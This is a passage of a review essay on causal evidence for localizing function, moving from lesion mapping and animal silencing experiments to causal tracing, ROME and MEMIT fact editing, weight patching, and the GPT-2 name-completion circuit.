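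In May 2026, Cui, Zhu and colleagues built such a test in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, partly with lesion data that the critics had compiled. They randomly moved each set of lesions around the brain 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and overlap, and compared each voxel with its own distribution across those random placements. A highly connected region like the insula therefore needs a stronger effect to reach significance than a poorly connected one. Some regions remained significant for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but none did for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from ten datasets, or for artificial lesions.

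The failure of the mixed and artificial sets is reassuring, since a sound test should reject them. The migraine result is harder to interpret because there were only 11 lesions, so the test could have missed a real network. The map for visual deficits highlighted the visual cortex and the relay that feeds it, but lesions that impair vision tend to lie in the visual system, whose areas are strongly interconnected.

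Cui and colleagues also compared two forms of anosognosia: unawareness of one's own paralysis and unawareness of one's own blindness. After they subtracted what the two maps shared, what remained was mostly in the motor system for paralysis and the visual system for blindness. A mixed pool cannot provide this matched comparison. The comparison separates the two conditions, but the difference may come from the paralysis and blindness themselves rather than from patients' unawareness of them.

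Even a map that passes all these tests shows only that the lesions behind a symptom share unusual connections. If disrupting that network causes the symptom, the map should also predict which new patients will develop it. Boes told The Transmitter that his laboratory often finds the maps improve such predictions, but a 2020 study that Askham describes found that the method could not predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

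## Silencing and stimulating brain areas: songbird, rat and monkey experiments

In animals, unlike in stroke patients, experimenters can choose which brain tissue to disable and can restore its function afterwards. The drug muscimol silences the neurons around an injection site for a few hours. With optogenetics, which is faster, researchers genetically modify neurons to make light-sensitive proteins, then switch the neurons on or off with light. Many neuroscientists came to regard temporary silencing as a cleaner test than a lesion because the brain has little time to reorganize.

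An accident in Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard cast doubt on this view. His group had trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat did this with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Muscimol in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, left the rats unable to perform the task. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015), Ölveczky then accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the region with a toxin. Ten days later, without any further practice, the rat could still press the lever correctly.

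### Songs and lever presses

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) systematically compared temporary and permanent interventions. In five rats, muscimol sharply reduced the share of correctly timed presses, although they estimated that it directly affected far less tissue than the group's earlier lesions had removed. In five other rats, activating motor cortex with light too weak to move a resting rat's paw also disrupted the skill. Yet rats with permanent lesions performed normally when the group first tested them, five to ten days after surgery.

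This has two possible explanations. The skill may never have depended on motor cortex, and the sudden change may have disrupted the other areas that control it. Or motor cortex may normally control the skill, and other areas took over after the lesion. The lack of practice counts against a takeover, because the replacement areas would presumably have had to learn the skill, and the rats came back with the same idiosyncratic movements as before.

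Otchy and colleagues also studied how suddenly silencing one brain area affects others in zebra finches, whose song circuit is much better understood. An area called HVC is thought to generate the timing of the courtship song, and a smaller area, Nif, sends it excitatory input. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which resumed singing their normal songs two days later. They silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, which sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled those of adult birds without HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

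They then destroyed Nif on one side in other birds while recording from HVC. In the four birds with nearly complete lesions, HVC's activity dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing recovered by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from losing Nif rather than from the electric current used to make the lesion.

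Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery with a model of HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Input from Nif helps each group reach its firing threshold. When they removed this input, activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped before the end. When they let each neuron adjust its threshold until it was as active as before, the chain worked again. As the model predicts, the lesioned birds at first sang more slowly and broke off early.

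The songbird evidence for an off-target effect is strong, but it combines results from two groups of birds. The four birds with HVC recordings sang while they were recovering, so practice could have helped them. The birds with lesions on both sides had no practice before their songs returned, but they had no HVC recordings. In the rats, the disturbance of downstream areas is an inference, because Otchy and colleagues did not record from them.

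They call an area *permissive* if a behavior needs its activity in the short run but gets no essential information from it, and *instructive* if it contributes information or computation that the behavior cannot get elsewhere. By this definition, Nif is permissive for adult song, much like the neuron whose constant output later layers relied on. A language model's weights stay fixed unless somebody retrains it, so it cannot recover from an ablation as HVC did, although other parts of the model may still compensate within the same run.

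Recovered behavior does not prove that the original mechanism has returned. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a songbird brain area. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then again closely resembled the originals, but some features of HVC's activity remained abnormal.

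### Was the area never needed, or did the brain compensate?

Permanent lesions have off-target effects too. After researchers used suction to remove the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, monkeys had trouble relearning which objects brought a reward. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes how Rudebeck and colleagues traced this deficit to nerve fibers that pass through the area. Monkeys relearned normally when the team killed the area's neurons with a toxin that spares such fibers, but the deficit returned when the team removed only a small part of the area to cut the fibers. After full lesions by either suction or toxin, monkeys that had eaten their fill of one food failed to adjust their choices, so the area itself does seem to help update the value of rewards.

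Even if a lesion damages only its target, recovery is ambiguous. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, cite a study of barrel cortex, which processes signals from a mouse's whiskers. Briefly silencing it impaired performance on a whisker task, but mice recovered within about two days of losing it permanently, and this recovery depended on experience. Barrel cortex could be permissive, or instructive with a backup that learns quickly.

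Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage test to separate these possibilities and applied it to primary visual cortex (V1) in 13 mice. The mice licked when they saw a striped patch, and the researchers measured how much contrast the mice needed to detect it. In the first stage, the researchers silenced V1 for about two seconds on a third of the trials, and the mice needed much more contrast on those trials. In the second, they silenced V1 throughout each session for six days, and the mice largely recovered. In the last stage, they again silenced V1 on a third of the trials.

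The deficit returned on the first day of brief silencing, which suggests that V1 is not merely permissive. If it were, the areas that detect the patch should by then have adjusted to working without V1, and brief silencing should no longer have mattered. V1 was active between sessions, but the other areas do not seem to have lost their adjustment overnight, because the mice did not perform badly at the start of sessions of continuous silencing. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice use V1 by default and switch to another source of information when V1 is unavailable for long enough.

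This is probably right, but we know less about what happened downstream than we do from the songbird recordings. Continuous silencing reduced V1's activity by about 76%, so the mice might have learned to use what was left. Seven mice also regained much of their sensitivity after the researchers surgically removed V1, which is evidence against that explanation. But Quintana and colleagues did not record from whatever took over. The results would be the same even if V1 supplied only background drive, provided a downstream area could switch quickly between one setting for when V1 is active and another for when it is silent. It is also unclear how quickly the mice recovered. According to the main text, they had recovered by the first full day of continuous silencing, but the p-values in a figure caption imply that they had not. Both support recovery by the sixth day.

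### Silencing two areas together

Researchers also disable two areas together to check whether one can make up for the loss of the other. Stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a monkey's eyes jump to a new position. Each area has its own connection to the brainstem circuit that moves the eyes. Bell and Bultitude report that monkeys have only temporary trouble making these jumps after permanently losing one of the areas, but lasting trouble after losing both.

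This resembles units *a* and *b* in the three-unit network, except that *b* takes over from *a* immediately. In another experiment that Bell and Bultitude describe, researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two pathways worked independently, the stimulation should have moved the eyes as usual. It failed in about half of the cases, and in the others the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. The double lesion therefore shows that either area can become enough to move the eyes after the brain reorganizes, but not that either is enough in an intact brain.

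Other backups take effect immediately. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied mice that had to wait briefly before licking to the left or right. During the wait, activity in the premotor cortex on both sides of the brain reflects the planned direction. When the researchers silenced one side, its planning activity returned soon after the silencing ended, but when they silenced both sides, it did not return. Each side could still maintain the plan by itself after they cut the fibers between the hemispheres, so the intact brain apparently keeps two working copies and uses one to restore the other.

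Often, though, it is unclear whether a backup area was already active before the silencing. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two motor areas together impaired mice more than silencing either one alone. The two areas may have been doing the same job all along, or one may have quickly taken over when the other was silenced.

Silencing one brain area disturbs some connected areas much more than others. Li, Chen and colleagues note in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* that silencing premotor cortex on one side has little effect on activity on the other side, despite abundant connections, whereas silencing the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, makes cortical activity collapse. They also found that optogenetic silencing spread well beyond the illuminated spot, because neighboring neurons lost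 input, and that neurons typically became overactive when the light went off. Some effects that researchers attribute to a small area may therefore come from its neighbors or from this rebound.

### Stimulating area MT

In 1990, Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome changed what monkeys reported seeing by stimulating neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) of the visual cortex. Each MT neuron responds most strongly to motion in one direction, called its preferred direction, and neighboring neurons have similar preferred directions. The monkeys watched a cloud of dots, only some of which moved together, and reported the direction of motion with an eye movement. On some trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through a small cluster of neurons. If the cluster's preferred direction was upward, for example, the monkeys reported upward motion more often, as if more dots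 had been moving up. The current significantly shifted the monkeys' reports at about half of the sites, nearly always toward the preferred direction of the neurons there.

The match between the neurons' preferred direction and the monkeys' bias is the most persuasive part of the result. A current that only distracted the monkeys would have made them less accurate without favoring the preferred direction, and a general tendency to look one way would not have changed with the preference of the neurons at each site. The current seems to have acted through the signal these neurons normally carry, though it may have altered the monkeys' decisions without altering what they saw. As with steering, this does not show that MT is necessary for the judgment.

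Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need MT to judge motion by silencing it with the drug muscimol in two animals. The monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. Performance recovered within the same session when the researchers moved the display to a part of the visual field outside the silenced neurons' coverage, so the drug had not just made the monkeys less alert. Together, the stimulation and silencing results are good evidence that judgments of motion normally use signals from MT.

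### The dispute over area LIP

The lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a later stage in the same system, seemed even more likely to be where the decision is made. While a monkey watches the dots, the firing of many LIP neurons gradually rises or falls, faster when the motion is stronger. Shadlen and Gold (2004), in *The Neurophysiology of Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, describe decisions in terms of activity that accumulates a "weight of evidence" for or against the alternatives.

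Katz and colleagues measured the choice probability of each neuron in the two areas, then silenced each area in turn. Choice probability is how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice when the stimulus is the same, with 0.5 meaning chance.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion direction | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

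The monkeys could apparently do without LIP, even though its activity predicted their choices better than the other area's did. The injections had clearly worked, since electrodes confirmed that LIP neurons were silent, and monkeys free to choose either of two targets chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often. Katz and colleagues also looked for compensation, but found no deficit that faded within or across sessions. Placing both targets on the affected side, so that LIP in the other hemisphere could help less, made no clear difference either.

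Earlier stimulation experiments had suggested that LIP does matter, since a weak current there slightly biased monkeys' choices and changed their reaction times. Katz and colleagues reply that such a current can also excite connected areas. They also acknowledge a gap in their own design, since they placed a response target in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons cover, but never placed the moving dots there.

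In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman tested both arrangements. Both produced deficits, but the deficits were larger when the stimulus was in the affected part of the visual field. They concluded that LIP contributes more to evaluating what the monkey sees than to planning where it will look.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, suspected that compensation had hidden LIP's role. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as the two earlier studies, in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, and tracked the effect trial by trial. Two monkeys judged the motion of dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. In sessions with a clear initial bias, the monkeys at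 first chose correctly about 60% of the time when the target on that side was correct and 80% to 100% of the time when the other target was correct.

In most sessions, the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, and it was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol. LIP neurons stayed silent throughout, so LIP had not recovered. After the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the side that the silencing did not affect, so they had compensated on the trained task without overcoming the general bias. Jeurissen and colleagues write that "causation does not imply necessity" and conclude that a negative result cannot rule out a causal role.

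Their results conflict less with those of Katz and colleagues than they first seem to. The clear effect was a bias against one side, while changes in sensitivity varied between monkeys. Katz and colleagues had found a similar bias when the monkeys chose freely, though not when they judged motion. The bias could mean that LIP helps select targets on one side of space but doesn't accumulate evidence about motion. *Motor role of parietal cortex in a monkey model of hemispatial neglect* (2015) supports this interpretation with a double dissociation, in which silencing LIP biased choices made with the eyes and silencing a neighboring area biased choices made with the arm.

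Jeurissen and colleagues answer that silencing LIP in one hemisphere should cause a bias, not a loss of sensitivity, because the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents the evidence for both options. That is plausible, but it makes their experiment a weak test of whether LIP accumulates evidence. They also suggest that Katz and colleagues missed the bias because they silenced too little tissue and used conspicuous motion that gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. To find out which difference mattered, someone would have to repeat Katz and colleagues' task with the larger injections.

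The brain can also compensate when part of MT is silenced. In 2018, Christopher Fetsch and colleagues used light to suppress a small part of MT, which biased judgments of motion only briefly. Jeurissen and colleagues describe this as compensation within a single trial. The large loss that Katz and colleagues found after silencing MT therefore seems to depend on the method or the amount of tissue silenced.

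The effect of silencing an area also depends on the task. Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019), in *Task-dependent changes in the large-scale dynamics and necessity of cortical regions*, silenced areas across the upper surface of the cortex on both sides while animals navigated a virtual maze. When a visible cue guided the animals, only a few of the areas impaired performance when silenced. When the animals had to accumulate evidence or remember it after it disappeared, silencing areas across much of the cortex impaired performance. An area may therefore be necessary for some decisions but not others.

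### Ranking causal evidence

In 2022, Shan Siddiqi, Michael Fox, Josef Parvizi and Konrad Kording proposed a scale for the strength of causal evidence in human brain mapping. They adapted it from the criteria that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill had used to argue that smoking causes lung cancer.

A method gets one point for each of six things it can establish:

- the cause came before the effect
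- the outcome would have been different without it
- the effect is specific to the location
- a larger dose has a larger effect
- experimenters can produce the effect by manipulating the cause
- different approaches agree

It gets another half point if the effect is reversible. Brain scans of people at rest score 0. Strokes and other incidental lesions score 4½, deliberate surgical lesions 5, and targeted stimulation 5½. Only a combination of causal methods gets the full 6½.

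Siddiqi and colleagues argue that if damage to a circuit causes a symptom and stimulation of the same circuit relieves it, the two results together are stronger causal evidence than either alone. This makes sense when the methods have different weaknesses. A stroke can damage neighboring areas and passing fibers, while it is often unclear whether stimulation excites or inhibits the tissue. Stimulating MT changed monkeys' reports in the direction expected from the neurons' preferences, and silencing it made the monkeys worse at the same task.

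Agreement between interventions is less informative when they share a weakness. In the lever-pressing rats, silencing and stimulating motor cortex were both targeted and reversible, and both disrupted the skill. But permanent lesions left the skill intact. Silencing and stimulation had both suddenly changed the input to the same downstream areas, a shared weakness that a high score on the scale would not have revealed.

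Siddiqi and colleagues use the scale to find places to treat, not to localize a computation. They count an event as a cause if it changes the probability of an outcome with all else equal. Under that definition, Nif is a cause of a finch's song, and an experimenter can disrupt the song by intervening there. But the song cannot be stored in Nif, because a finch still sings it after losing Nif on both sides.

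## Facts in the middle layers of GPT models

Perhaps the best-known localization claim about language models is that GPT models recall facts in the MLP blocks of their middle layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued for it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, mainly using GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They first copied activations between runs to find where the model recalls a fact, then edited the weights there and took the success of the edits as confirmation. A year later, other researchers found that for individual facts, the results of copying activations hardly predict how well the edits work.

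### Tracing one fact

The method for finding the place, causal tracing, is a kind of denoising in which random noise takes the place of a second prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example from GPT-J, a similar model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. The prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and tracing it takes three kinds of run:

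1. In the clean run, the experimenter feeds in the prompt and saves every activation. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In a restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

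The experimenter makes a restored run for every token and layer, and measures how much of the lost probability each one recovers:

effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If restoring some activation brought "Seattle" back up to 0.462, for example, the effect would be 0.461/0.922, or one half.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle") in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery seemed to come from the MLP blocks, because restoring their outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The traces had a second peak at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, but any method would show one there, since the model's answer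 is computed from that position.

The MLP figure comes from restoring about ten neighboring layers at once, because restoring one block's output has too little effect to recover the answer. The window size affects where the effect peaks. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows, the peaks for individual facts spread toward the first and last layers, mainly because a wide window can't be centered on a layer near either end.

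As in the "Nobel Peace" example, a peak at layer 15 could reflect work done by earlier layers. To address part of this problem, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token as before, but held the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern. The model therefore seems to need the middle MLP blocks to turn clean information from the lowest layers into an answer. This is better evidence for a role of those blocks than the peak alone.

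From these results, they hypothesized that the middle MLP blocks take in an encoding of the subject and output facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle blocks could store any given fact equally well.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

Tracing intervenes on activations, but the hypothesis also concerns weights. To test that part, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle.

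ROME treats the block's second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the vector of neuron activations for a subject, and the value Wk is what the block adds to the residual stream. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k* for the Space Needle by averaging the neuron activations at its last token over several short texts that end with its name.
2. Find a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris". The search uses gradient descent on the block's output, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
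3. Change W so that it maps k* to v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + u(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where u = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C measures how keys vary and overlap in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W_new by k* cancels the denominator of u and leaves Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by u times the scalar (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk.

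Suppose a block has two neurons and a single output, with W = (2, 3) and C equal to the identity matrix. The key (1, 0) gives 2, and we want it to give 5. The formula changes W to (5, 3). The key (0, 1) still gives 3, but the output for the key (0.5, 1), which overlaps with (1, 0), rises from 4 to 5.5. An edit can therefore also change the output for other subjects whose keys resemble the target's.

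Meng and colleagues measured this spillover with CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts to insert, each with paraphrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original answer in practically every case and on 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but the correct answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of the prompts about similar subjects.

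ROME can still seriously damage a model when the denominator of u is unusually small, because the update is then very large. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL to complete "China is located on the continent of" with "Antarctica". The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fifty-fold. Other researchers had found that such collapses occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

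Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and several token positions. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalized best around layer 18, close to where the average trace peaked. They concluded that they understood "where factual associations are stored" and how.

The same group's next method, MEMIT, spreads an edit over several middle layers. It computes the total change needed at the last of these layers, then works upward from the first, dividing what is still missing equally among the layers left. With five layers, the first supplies a fifth of the change, the second a quarter of the remainder, and so on. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that this scales to about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. ROME and MEMIT are clearly useful editors, but the reasons could be unrelated to where the model stored the original facts.

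### Does tracing predict where an edit works?

Meng and colleagues compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average editing success there. Hase and colleagues made the comparison separately for each fact. In GPT-J, the standard place to edit is layer 6 or its neighbors, but the traces of many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best where that fact's trace is strongest.

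They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J already completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was the rewrite score, the fraction of the possible gain in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict the rewrite score. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

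Those figures make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28, where ROME failed. That failure must account for almost all of the variance that the choice of layer explains. Average scores differed little among the other eight layers, so tracing had little variation to predict there.

The conclusion still holds on harder measures. When Hase and colleagues scored the edits on paraphrases, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added just 2.4 points. The results were similar for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues also tried zeroing MLP outputs instead of restoring them, but the effects didn't predict editing success either.

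Overwriting a fact is very different from restoring one, so tracing might be more useful for other kinds of edit. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four other tasks that resemble tracing more closely. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain". They tried each task with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the explained variance for any of these methods, in percentage points.

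| Task | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when the subject was corrupted | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely while noise corrupts the subject | 3.2 |

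Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same input and goal as tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose a layer. Tracing's failure to help with fact erasure is more surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help to remove it.

These experiments don't rule out noise in the traces of single facts as an explanation. Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two wordings for the Space Needle gave peaks at layers 18 and 14. If these few examples are typical, the correlation for individual facts would be weak even if tracing and editing were related. Averaging over many facts would remove much of the noise, which might be why the two averages of Meng and colleagues matched. This explanation still wouldn't support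 the storage claim, because a measurement that moves eight layers when someone rewords the sentence can't show which layer stores the fact.

### Restoring an answer and overriding it

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer where the trace is weak because it overrides the original fact. ROME searches for an addition to the residual stream that makes the rest of the model produce the new answer. Even if the search succeeds, the old association may still be intact in other layers, outweighed by the new one. Similarly, in the three-unit network, driving *c* controlled the output even though *c* had no part in the original behavior.

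An example from Benz and colleagues fits this explanation. They multiplied GPT-2 XL's residual stream after each layer by the model's final matrix, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. For "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (of "South Africa") became the top candidate at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was the top candidate by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored fact with another, the new answer should have become the top candidate at about the same layer as the old one.

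Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to the original conjecture that any middle block could store any fact. But they find their hypothesis puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and they cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT as evidence that rearranging layers does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited work from the same year to argue the opposite, that exchanging layers changes little.

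A strong trace shows that restoring clean information at a certain place is enough to recover the answer in an otherwise corrupted run, while a successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to replace the answer. Neither shows which weights the model originally used to store "Seattle". The edit results support editable localization, as described in the first section, only if edits elsewhere work less well.

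Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where representations carry factual information during a run, and that its failure to predict the best edit doesn't make this result wrong. They also credit it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average. This defense of tracing is reasonable, but it undermines the argument that editing confirms what tracing found, because success at one can't validate the other if the two methods answer different questions.

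Many earlier studies validated localization claims by intervening at the suggested location without checking whether the same intervention worked elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, checked this for truthfulness and found that optimized edits at random attention heads worked about as well as those at the suggested heads.

### Choosing a layer in 2026

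Researchers still use tracing to decide where to edit. *Moir* (2026) proposes an editing method and reports that the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the traces as "storage patterns". In GPT-J, formulas and verbal descriptions of rules peaked in layers 2 to 4 and specific instances in layers 13 to 15, so its method edits different layers for each.

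Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether it is worth choosing a layer for each fact. They edited every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for all of them. On CounterFact, the single layer achieved 98.7% rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL, against 100% for the best layer for each fact. The 100% is an upper limit, because it depends on seeing every result before choosing the layer. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, at 82.6% against 89.0%. The layer that tracing selected for WikiBio achieved only 68.9%.

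They also proposed choosing the layer by its gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the layer's weights would most increase the model's error on an answer. For each layer, they multiply the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one, sum the products over a sample of facts, and pick the layer with the highest total. In GPT-2 XL, layers chosen this way improved the overall editing score by an average of 1.94% over layers chosen by tracing, which in turn did better than layers chosen at random. Averaged over many facts, tracing is therefore a passable guide to where edits work, but measuring editing success directly on a small sample of facts is safer.

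Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that tracing and editing results can disagree even when averaged. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. In two such models, LLaDA and Dream, tracing again pointed to the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. Park and Jo then edited facts in a four-layer window, moved the window through the model, and compared editing success with the average trace. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

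Dream's low correlation does not seem to come from a faulty trace, because zeroing MLP outputs and a gradient-based measure each agreed with tracing almost perfectly across Dream's layers (0.98 in both cases). All three localization methods therefore predicted editing success poorly. Park and Jo chose their layers by measuring editing success directly.

### Moving weights instead of activations

It makes sense to test a claim about weights by intervening on weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, start with a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. They copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model, keep the prompt the same, and measure how much of the tuned model's behavior appears.

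They tested instruction following, such as answering entirely in capital letters, rather than factual recall. To score a transplant, they found a direction in the tuned model's activations that separates prompts with the instruction from the same prompts without it. They measured how far the transplant moved the base model's activations along that direction, as a fraction of the gap between the two models. For comparison, they also transplanted activations, copying a head's or neuron's output from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt, and scored the effect the same way.

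The two methods mostly selected different parts. In Llama-3.2-3B on the capital-letters task, activation patching selected mainly attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching selected mainly neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of those heads ruined performance, but restoring them alone brought back little of it. Restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads. On average across those heads and six tasks, weight patching had directly selected about 35% of these neurons.

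They interpret the early neurons as carrying what the model learned in instruction tuning, and the heads as collecting and forwarding that signal later. A peak in causal tracing does not rule out this kind of arrangement, because a part can be decisive during a run due to what it receives, even if the weights that training changed to produce the behavior are elsewhere.

Weight patching locates differences between two models, so it can't show where a single model stores something. Sun and colleagues used only six tasks, the ones for which they could find a reliable direction. Copying one part at a time can also miss changes that have an effect only in combination. That may matter here, because ablating a small group of the early neurons could make performance collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behavior.

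To apply the method to facts, researchers could train a model on a new fact, copy the changed weights into the original model one layer at a time, and compare the results with a causal trace of the same fact. This would test storage more directly than ROME does, because ordinary training would determine where the fact is stored. But the result would apply only to that round of training, which might store a new fact in a different place from where pretraining stored "Seattle".

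## Name completion in GPT-2: compensation and unused pathways

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

Researchers still test localization methods on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, although the model dates from 2019 and its 124 million parameters are tiny by current standards. They use it partly because studying it revealed two ways in which interventions can mislead. Ablation can make an important head look dispensable, because other parts make up for its loss. Patching a direction can make a part look important even though the model doesn't normally use it.

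### The circuit and its tests

Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a simple algorithm that finds the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has occurred before. Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Three name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

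They found these heads by working backward from the output with path patching. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same grammar but three different names, so no name was repeated. Their main measure was the margin, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. It averaged 3.56 in the intact model, which gave the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts.

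They also tested what the name movers do. When one of these heads attends fully to a name, its output puts that name among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is evidence of how the heads work, which ablation alone would not have provided.

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, which left a margin of 3.10, or 87% of the original. But they left all the MLP blocks running, and the model can't do the task without any of the MLP blocks after the first layer. So the 26 heads are nearly sufficient only in combination with parts that nobody had analyzed.

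A minimal circuit has no superfluous heads. "Interpretability in the Wild" tested each head by first removing a set of other heads, chosen so that the remaining circuit would depend on the head being tested. Removing that head then changed the margin between the correct and incorrect names by at least 1% of its original value in every case, which is a low bar.

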